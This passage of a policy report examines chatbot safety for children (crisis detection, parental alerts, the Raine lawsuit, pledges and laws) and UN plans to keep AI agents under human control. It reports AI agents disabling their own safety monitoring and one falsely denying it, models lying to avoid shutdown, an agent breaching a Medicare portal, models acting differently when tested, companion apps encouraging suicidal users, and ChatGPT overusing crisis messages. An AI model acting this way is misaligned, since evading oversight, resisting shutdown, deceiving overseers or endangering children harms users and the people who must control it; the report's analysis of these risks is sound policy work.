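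Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few cases. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of children not in crisis instead of 1%, there would be about 20,000 false alarms, and more than half of all alerts would be real. Having staff review alerts, as OpenAI does, would also raise the share that are real. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and passed on 95% of the real ones, about 72% of the remaining alerts would be real. But they would wrongly dismiss alerts about 1,350 children in crisis, and strangers would read the private conversations of about 200,000 children who were not in crisis.

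The wording of the pledge matters here too. If 5% of children show signs of distress in a given week, and the detector is as accurate for distress as for crisis, it would raise about 1.09 million alerts, nearly five times as many as before. About 83% would be real, but no helpline is likely to have the staff to answer them. A company could match its response to the danger by suggesting that a sad child talk to someone and connecting a child who has a plan with a live counsellor.

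Even a mild response, such as giving crisis resources, can do harm if a chatbot overuses it. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the experts had judged not to need any. Common Sense Media worries that a teenager who keeps seeing such messages may stop reading them before one is needed.

### Stop, or keep talking?

The case for ending a conversation is strongest when the chatbot itself is doing harm. In a test by Liao and colleagues, companion apps often encouraged people who had a suicide plan, and ending the conversation removes that danger. Continuing can also deepen a child's reliance on the chatbot. Chatbots without instructions about teenagers failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when simulated teenagers declined outside help than when they accepted it.

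Ending the conversation abruptly is also risky. Some children have nobody else they feel able to tell, and they may feel rejected again if a chatbot shuts down just after they confide in it. They may also be less direct next time, and chatbots miss about half of indirect signs. Others may move to an app with weaker safeguards that doesn't cut them off.

No study described here tested either outcome on real children. A chatbot can stop its normal service without ending the conversation. It can drop the homework or role play, refuse dangerous requests, ask whether the child is safe, and keep replying until a person takes over. This fits the pledge better than a shutdown, which would leave the child alone if no one else had arrived.

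The results on dependence also support this approach. With instructions written for teenagers, declining help raised the failure rate by only 1.6 points instead of 17.6. Many of the improved answers were only partly adequate, so a chatbot with these instructions is still not a safe substitute for a counsellor. It may be good enough for the ten minutes before a counsellor picks up, if the company has tested it for that. If an app tends to encourage suicidal users, it is probably safer for it to shut down and leave a hotline number on the screen.

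### Reaching a person, and what happens next

Common Sense Media's testers also tried to find out what triggers a parent alert. They created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. During several weeks of broader testing, they received four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour.

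OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Alerts can take hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and most of the tests may have ended before then, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no alerts. The delay could therefore explain some of the missing alerts, but apparently not all. Even where it does, a family that set up alerts in response to an emergency would have received none for the first few hours.

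OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing figures. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky noted in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the company had not said how many accounts were linked, how long alerts took or how often they failed. Faster handovers are possible on a smaller scale. When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures of distress led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

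A parent is not always the right person to call. One of the teenagers the testers invented lived with an abusive father and was terrified that he would find out. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that a professional they confide in will call their parents. If alerts go only to parents, some of the children in most danger will keep quiet. A safer system would let a child choose another trusted adult in advance, or send the case to a child helpline whose staff know how to deal with abuse at home. In February 2026, OpenAI planned a similar feature for adults, in which the company would notify a "trusted contact" if a user seemed to need support.

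The child should also know what will happen after they confide in a chatbot. In one test on a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact the parents, although parental alerts were switched on. A teenager who confided because of that assurance and then faced a worried parent might not confide again.

In an emergency, a chatbot company may have to call the police or an ambulance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that calling the authorities "may be very reasonable", but the company had not then published a policy on when it would do so or whom it would call, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. A police visit could save a child's life, but it could also badly frighten a family if the alert was a false alarm set off by a song lyric. Because only one alert in eight is real, a company couldn't responsibly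 send the police without having a person check first.

Follow-up seems to be the least developed step. The alerts that Common Sense Media received didn't give the time of the conversation, and no further alerts came when the account discussed suicide and self-harm again. In another test, the tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then told ChatGPT to forget it because it was a joke. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but deleted the details from its memory, so it could not have asked about them the next day. Keeping them would also have a drawback, because the company would hold a lasting record of a child's mental health.

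### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

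The two sides' accounts of the warnings could both be true, because a chatbot can repeat a hotline number 100 times while nobody at the company contacts the user. Under Guterres's rule, that would not count as connecting a child to human support, but the court has to decide whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the death.

OpenAI has also disputed other families' allegations, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). By February 2026 a court had combined a number of mental health cases against the company into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, arguing that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

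Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The claim that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because the states can compare the company's promises with what ChatGPT did and don't have to establish why a particular teenager died.

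## What binds companies: pledges, the Paris commitments and law

The AI Child Safety Pledge doesn't bind anyone yet. Its only text seems to be the passage in Guterres's Geneva speech. By early December 2026, five months after the speech, there was no public indication that any company or government had signed it, or that the UN had chosen anyone to check compliance. Guterres said that when a child is harmed, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", but his speech set no penalty.

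The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, which began in Geneva the day after the speech, is the closest thing to an organisation behind the pledge. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 founding countries and six UN bodies. In September the co-chairs (France, Spain, Kenya and Australia) presented a work plan supported by 26 states and eight UN entities, according to Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026). Joining the coalition does not mean signing the pledge. Coalition members promised to write practical guidance, share evidence and give children a say in how AI is designed, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

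### What companies and governments signed in Paris

The Child Summit produced a document for companies to sign, the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children. It seems weaker than what Macron had promised. As the Forum opened, he called for a ban on AI wherever it threatens children, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) quotes him announcing on 9 November that AI companies would accept the principle of "pre-certification" before their models reached children. The charter, published the next day, omits the word "certification", the newspaper reports, and leaves testing before release to the companies, "where relevant" (*lorsque cela est pertinent*).

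Le Courrier de France describes itself as entirely AI-produced, so its account needs corroboration. The official outline of the charter is consistent with that account. The headings in the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) cover common principles, independent research, the organisation of a research programme, and evaluation methods. None mentions certification, compliance or penalties.

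OpenAI is one of the signatories. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published two days after the Summit, it also promised $2 million for the coalition's research network. Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. OpenAI's summary gives no deadline for testing a product and names no outside body that could delay a release.

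The research programme could still be useful if the companies give researchers some of the records of what children say to chatbots. But studies of products already on the market would not be pre-access testing.

The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of governments, including the United Arab Emirates, also joined a declaration on 10 November. This was probably the Children First Declaration launched at the Summit. That declaration does not by itself give companies any new legal duties.

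The French presidency's description of the forum's result is narrower than the pledge. According to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), participants committed to ensuring that AI tools "intended for children" (*destinés aux enfants*) are tested and evaluated beforehand. Guterres's rule covers any system "accessible to children".

A test of tools intended for children would cover ChatGPT's teen version but not the ordinary version, which a 12-year-old can use by entering a false date of birth. The narrower wording also discourages companies from building a separate version for teenagers, because they would have to test it, while a competitor that lets teenagers use its adult product would not have to test that product.

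The wider wording also has drawbacks. *From principles to practice* (UNICEF, 2026) describes a workshop that UNICEF held in July for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. Participants pointed out that families share devices and that many products have both adult and child users. Stronger protections for children can make such a product less useful to adults. One way to limit this problem would be to require a minimum level of protection in every product that children use, and stricter settings where the company has good reason to think the user is a child.

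### Rules with legal force

Companies already have some legal duties to children, though these vary by country. The table compares one treaty with four sets of rules that apply to companies directly.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty towards children | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | Every UN member state except the United States | Protect children's rights, including against harm by businesses | A UN committee reviews each state's record but can't impose fines |
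| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Do not exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm | National authorities and the European Commission; fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Have a procedure for suicidal users; remind known minors to take breaks | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
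| Brazil's Law 15.211 | Suppliers of digital products aimed at children or likely to be used by them | Manage risks to children's safety and health | Data protection agency; fines up to 10% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation |
| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including companion chatbots | Keep sexual and self-harm content away from children | eSafety Commissioner; penalties up to A$49.5 million |

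The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child protects everyone under 18 but doesn't mention AI. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors it published General Comment 25, which explains how the treaty applies to digital technology. The committee wrote that states should require businesses to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results. A general comment is an authoritative interpretation, not a law, and a government that ignores it risks little more than criticism at its next review. The United States, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based, has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it isn't bound by the treaty.

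More than 100 organisations, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, want governments to go further. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* sets out their demands, which include proof of safety before a system goes on sale and meaningful penalties for violations. The organisations say these proposals create no new obligations and only put existing commitments into practice. That is reasonable as a claim about governments, which have already accepted a general duty to protect children. But companies in most places would face a new requirement to prove safety before release, and the Convention doesn't say governments must choose this method.

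The EU AI Act applies to companies directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission gave the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

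A chatbot that gives a teenager careless advice about medication would probably not break this ban, even if the advice was dangerous, because carelessness isn't exploitation. The regulator also has to show that a system breaks the ban, whereas under the pledge the company would have to prove that its system is safe. The Act comes closer to the pledge for "high-risk" systems, whose developers must consider possible harm to under-18s before selling them. These systems include AI that grades pupils or decides admissions, but not companion chatbots as such. Lawmakers have postponed the duties until December 2027.

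California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines them by what they can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, so a general chatbot may qualify even if its maker sells it as an office assistant. The operator must have a procedure to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

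SB 243 falls short of the pledge's third rule because it lets operators give a child a hotline number without connecting them to a person. Its extra duties for children apply only when the operator knows the user is a child, so they don't help a child who has passed as an adult. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. These reports will provide some of the figures now missing, but they won't show how many children in crisis the chatbot failed to detect.

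Brazil's Law 15.211, in force since March 2026, covers digital products that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use, so a popular general chatbot would be hard to exclude. Australia's codes have applied to companion chatbots, also since March 2026. They focus on keeping children away from sexual, violent and self-harm material, and can require age checks, but they do less to keep a lonely child from becoming dependent on a friendly chatbot.

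None of these rules requires an independent body to approve a general chatbot before children can use it, which is the main part of Guterres's proposal. They do already require some of what he wants on crises and harmful content.

### School bans limit use, not design

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These restrictions apply to students and don't require AI companies to change their products.

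A school district can act quickly because it doesn't need to decide what makes a chatbot safe or persuade a foreign company to cooperate. Its control is strongest over school devices and during lessons. At home, pupils can still talk to companion chatbots or have ChatGPT write their essays.

A complete ban in school fits poorly with the evidence on learning, because it stops supervised use, which had the best results, and leaves most unsupervised use alone. It may still be sensible for young children, on whom there is hardly any research, or as a temporary measure while a district decides which tools to allow. Neither ban would do much about the use of AI for companionship, which mostly happens outside lessons.

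### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

Voluntary pledges are usually defended as faster than laws, though some laws also move quickly. Companies signed the Paris charter four months after Guterres proposed his pledge. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until more than six and a half years later. But California's legislature took up SB 243 in early 2025, and it was in force within a year. The charter was quick partly because it left out the hardest element, an outside check that could stop a release.

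A company can also apply the same pledge in every country where it operates, but it chooses which pledges to make. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, supported the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a separate declaration about the most advanced models. Google and Meta did not sign it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Both had, however, joined an American accord on AI safety in September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*. That accord relies on companies to police themselves, and Euronews describes it as "moral" in the headline of *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026). A parent would need to know which documents each company had signed to know what protection to expect.

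Earlier pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft. These scores measure disclosure, so a company could have kept a promise without getting credit for it, though a promise that outsiders can't check is of limited use to the public.

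The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 were easier to check because they came with a deadline. Signatories promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before a summit in Paris the following February. Twenty companies eventually signed, and the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published plans in late 2025. Even after a company publishes a plan, people can dispute whether it has kept its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them.

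The most relevant precedent for the pledge is a set of child-safety principles. The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024) reports that technology companies had agreed to principles drawn up with Thorn, a child-protection organisation. One principle was to find and remove abuse images from training data. Amazon signed, and its later reports of suspected abuse images in such data suggest that it was keeping this promise. xAI, the maker of Grok and the company at the centre of the best-known failure, was not among the original signatories, so the principles did not apply to it.

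This record suggests that companies are more likely to keep a promise that is specific and that outsiders can check, though some still fail to. A promise to test products "where relevant" is neither specific nor checkable, because the company decides what is relevant.

Some participants in UNICEF's workshop said that companies have too little incentive to test for child safety before release, because testing costs money, delays the launch and can create legal risk if it finds a problem. A careful company could also lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. A law can impose the same delay on every company in a market, which is probably its greatest advantage over a pledge. OpenAI says it supports "strong, enforceable protections" for young people. That support has some value, although a large company can also afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

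Laws also have weaknesses. A fine deters a company only if the regulator has the staff to investigate and the company has something to lose in that country. Rules also differ between countries, and participants in the workshop complained that there was no global baseline for child safety. A law could also require a badly chosen test, and keep requiring it after companies had learned to pass it without making their products safer.

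A pledge can gain some legal force indirectly. American consumer protection law prohibits companies from misleading their customers, so a company that publicly promises to test for child safety and doesn't do it could face a lawsuit. The state attorneys general who are suing OpenAI already make a similar argument about its safety claims. But the risk of a lawsuit also gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

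The workshop's participants suggested a credible label or certificate for products that pass child-safety tests. Companies could adopt one without waiting for a law, and a school district that bought only certified products would give them a commercial reason to have their products tested. A certificate would not protect a child who uses an uncertified chatbot at home, so governments would still need to set a minimum standard for products sold directly to the public.

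## The UN bodies and the global framework Guterres wants

A certificate for child-safe chatbots would do little to address Guterres's other call in Paris, to govern AI before it escapes human control. He mostly uses "control" broadly, but researchers who study loss of control usually mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop or correct it.

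The worry is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a company database or the ability to run code. An agent can escape human control without having feelings or malice. If training rewards it for finishing a task, and a safety check or a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, it can earn the reward by getting around them.

### Evidence of agents getting out of hand

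In its first assessment, in July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nothing in the science guarantees agents will follow instructions. In the laboratory, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The Panel ran no experiments. It cites a 2024 survey, which is old for this field, as evidence that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, and laboratory researchers often build situations meant to provoke such behaviour. Evidence of this kind shows that models can behave this way but is little help in estimating how often they do so in ordinary use. The Panel also didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. According to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026), the Panel found that nobody can guarantee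 that AI won't cause such harm, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving in real use, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

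ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) bears more directly on control. It describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI found these two cases and could describe them, so its staff had not lost control in the full sense. But they would need monitoring to notice the next one. The published count is also hard to interpret, because it leaves out any cases OpenAI missed and doesn't come with the number of tasks its agents completed without trouble.

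METR examined the same risk at Anthropic, which had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

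If that is right, the main protection will weaken as models improve. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between about three and eight times as long in a year. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but they involve more steps that nobody checks.

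This evidence shows that AI agents sometimes break rules in real use, and that the companies' methods may not be good enough to tell when the problem becomes serious. It doesn't show that anyone is about to lose control of AI permanently, but it is a reasonable basis for Guterres's request, even for someone who doubts the more dramatic scenarios.

### The Panel advises and the Dialogue discusses

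The General Assembly set up two bodies in 2025, through resolution 79/325, to carry out the UN's mandate from the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence, and governments meet in the Global Dialogue to discuss what to do about it.

The Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to Shein. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the Panel. The United States and China have only two members each, although their companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Their small share strengthens the Panel's claim to speak for the world, but it doesn't give the Panel access to those models.

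The July assessment is preliminary, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Panel also publishes shorter briefs on single subjects. One on building countries' AI capacity came out the day before the Bridgetown summit in November, and the Panel plans another on AI and child safety. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a safeguard doesn't work but not which law to pass.

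The Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers: they can act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to matter. An annual report can't remove that problem, though the briefs may help.

The Global Dialogue is open to every government, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives figures of over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. Guterres said 111 of the countries were taking part in a discussion of AI governance for the first time.

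The Dialogue was meant for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice (United Nations, 2026), not for producing a treaty. In their summary of the meeting, its chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first two were that AI has both promise and wide-ranging effects, and that countries have very unequal means to develop and govern it. Hardly any government would dispute either point, and neither obliges governments to do anything.

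This may result from including nearly everyone, since a country that has never discussed AI governance is unlikely to accept detailed rules at its first meeting. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other forums for international cooperation are shrinking.

The two bodies are less closely connected than their formal arrangement suggests. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue (UN Geneva, 2025). But Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva discussions on safety, say that the scientists and the diplomats still work separately. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they ask for a formal channel between the two groups before the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Without one, delegates can leave the Panel's findings out of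 their discussions.

Resolution 79/325 limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI, and the organisers of the Bridgetown summit also excluded military uses. A framework based on this work would therefore probably not cover armed systems, where a loss of control could do the most immediate damage. Guterres wants governments to negotiate a separate, legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

### How the request sharpened

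At the launch of the Panel's report in July, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). On 16 September, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, he said voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

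As with child-safety testing, a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. It would be more willing to hold back if it could see that its rivals had stopped too, but training happens inside private data centres. Companies may therefore keep going even if they all prefer a slower pace. Guterres said that if development should slow when the risks become too great, the world needs "more than good intentions", but he did not ask for a pause himself.

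Guterres set a deadline for his request on 23 November, at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which he hosted with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. He asked member states "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

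The same day, he also made a softer call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to the UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica (2026). Governments could do that quickly. Meeting his one-year deadline would mean finishing the framework by November 2027, about six months after the New York meeting and almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office. When he set the deadline, the UN had not yet chosen his successor.

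The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips, so that every country could use a basic amount of computing power, and called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the document does not commit any government to action.

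Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Countries would use it to build their own national AI safety systems. This makes the one-year deadline more realistic, since governments can agree on guidance much faster than on law. It also means a company could ignore the framework wherever a government had not turned it into law.

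Guterres took the request to the Security Council on 24 November. Xinhua reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted governments to work toward the framework, "backed by credible and independent oversight". These are largely the elements he had listed in Bridgetown, where he had also included transparency requirements and help for countries that can't implement the rules alone.

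### Common baselines for frontier AI

A baseline would set minimum requirements for every developer of frontier AI, wherever it is based. Governments would first have to agree on which systems count. They could define them by the amount of computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure but misses smaller models that later become just as capable. Or they could define them by what a model can do, which is closer to the risk but depends on good tests.

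Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want developers to publish their safety procedures, and independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. They suggest assembling the baseline from existing texts, including the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Technical standards that engineers already use could supply the detail.

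Reusing these texts would save time, since negotiators might otherwise spend the whole year on definitions. But a baseline built from them could have little effect, even with wide support. Several of them leave open the hardest decision, which is where to set the threshold for unacceptable risk. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own, and the Scientific Panel notes that developers still define such thresholds without standard tests or outside verification. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work.

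### Common methods of evaluation

If two countries test the same model in different ways, neither can rely on the other's result. Common methods would let a country without its own laboratory use results from tests done elsewhere. National AI safety institutes and outside groups such as METR could do much of the testing. But the Scientific Panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" and says most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

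The tests have two weaknesses: companies can train models to do well on public questions, as with the child-safety tests, and the tests become too easy as models improve. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, the test can't show which is most capable.

A harder problem is that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and the usual remedy of running more tests doesn't help. As an invented example, suppose an agent breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and behaves well in all of those. The testers would see violations in only 0.5% of their tasks. Running ten times as many tests would measure that rate more precisely, but it would still be a tenth of the real one.

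Testers could avoid some of this by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Researchers have trained small programs to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. This requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. Companies resist giving that access because the model is their most valuable secret, and because details of how a model attacks computer systems could help criminals.

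METR's review shows how much access can matter. Anthropic let METR see examples withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers using a common method that relied on published documents would have missed this.

Models are often less safe in languages with little digital text. Countries can test for this without access to confidential information, because speakers of those languages can try a public chatbot themselves. The Panel's November brief recommends this kind of work, according to allAfrica, and says that more than 1,000 languages that AI serves poorly already have the foundations for better support. Such testing would also help protect children, since most published child-safety tests are in English.

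### Safeguards that match the risk

A test changes little unless someone has to act on the result. In September, Guterres spoke of identifying when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards. This implies agreeing in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must take certain precautions. These might include limiting who can use the model, stopping it from acting without approval, or not releasing it.

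The Scientific Panel warns that having a person approve every step an agent takes doesn't automatically improve the results. Somebody who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day may stop reading them. The Panel would use human reviewers where a task is uncertain or needs ethical judgement. It also points out that nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

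Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another's. In the Medicare breach, for example, a duty to report within days would have spared the Australian government a wait of about three months. Reporting would help less where nobody can act on the report. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Severe penalties could also make companies less willing to look for incidents or disclose them.

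In Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it must be "a condition of the sale". This is technically feasible for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can refuse requests from a given country. The switch would be much harder to use once banks and hospitals depended on the model. It wouldn't work at all for open-weight models, since people in the country would have their own copies.

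### Independent oversight

Somebody would have to check that companies follow the baseline and that the tests are conducted honestly. The Scientific Panel's present mandate is to assess evidence, not inspect companies, and the Dialogue is only a meeting. National regulators have legal powers, but only the few countries where frontier developers are based could easily use them to inspect a laboratory. A new international inspectorate would need money, expert staff and a right to enter laboratories, and a framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation can't grant that right.

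Oversight could therefore start out voluntary for companies and governments. It would probably work best with the companies that need it least. Guterres's objection to unverifiable pauses would also apply to it.

Verification is easier for hardware than for software. The Scientific Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%, so inspectors with access to both countries could reach about 90% of that computing power. One company dominates each of the main stages of AI chip production (chip design, manufacturing and the machines used to make the chips), which would make it feasible to track where large numbers of chips go. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer children's homework questions, and an inspector counting them from outside can't tell which they are doing. The Panel considers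 it an unsolved problem to verify that AI agents are honest and controllable.

### Aviation and nuclear energy as models

Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Aviation fits that description fairly well. A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until a national authority has approved the design, and other countries usually accept that approval after their own checks. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets common standards and audits how well governments apply them. Investigators study accidents to prevent future ones, separately from any court case about blame.

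Aviation is probably the better model for Guterres's framework because it combines shared standards with national enforcement. It also shows how oversight can fail. American regulators let Boeing do much of the certification of its 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. AI overseers who depend on a company's own tests would be in a similar position. After the second crash, one country after another grounded the plane without waiting for the American authorities. Mottley wants a similar power over AI models.

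Nuclear energy is a less suitable model for governing AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check mainly that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They can do this because they can weigh, seal and film uranium and plutonium. An AI model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. The inspectors also hold governments to account more than manufacturers. The main international agreements on nuclear accidents make the operator of a power plant liable and largely protect the companies that built it, so they would be an odd precedent for making AI developers answer for harm.

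Both systems rest on treaties. Delegates negotiated the aviation treaty in about five weeks in 1944, which suggests that a year can be enough, but they had decades of experience with aircraft and an earlier treaty from 1919 to build on. The nuclear agency took more than three and a half years, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its founding in July 1957. If the Panel's slower trend held for that long, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double about six times, to more than 60 times today's length.

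## Governments and companies for and against UN-led rules

The United States convened the 1944 aviation conference and proposed the nuclear agency, but it opposes global rules for AI. Most of the other governments quoted below want some form of international cooperation but disagree about who should write the rules. Security Council members had the same disagreement in September 2025, when they split over whether governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

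### The United States

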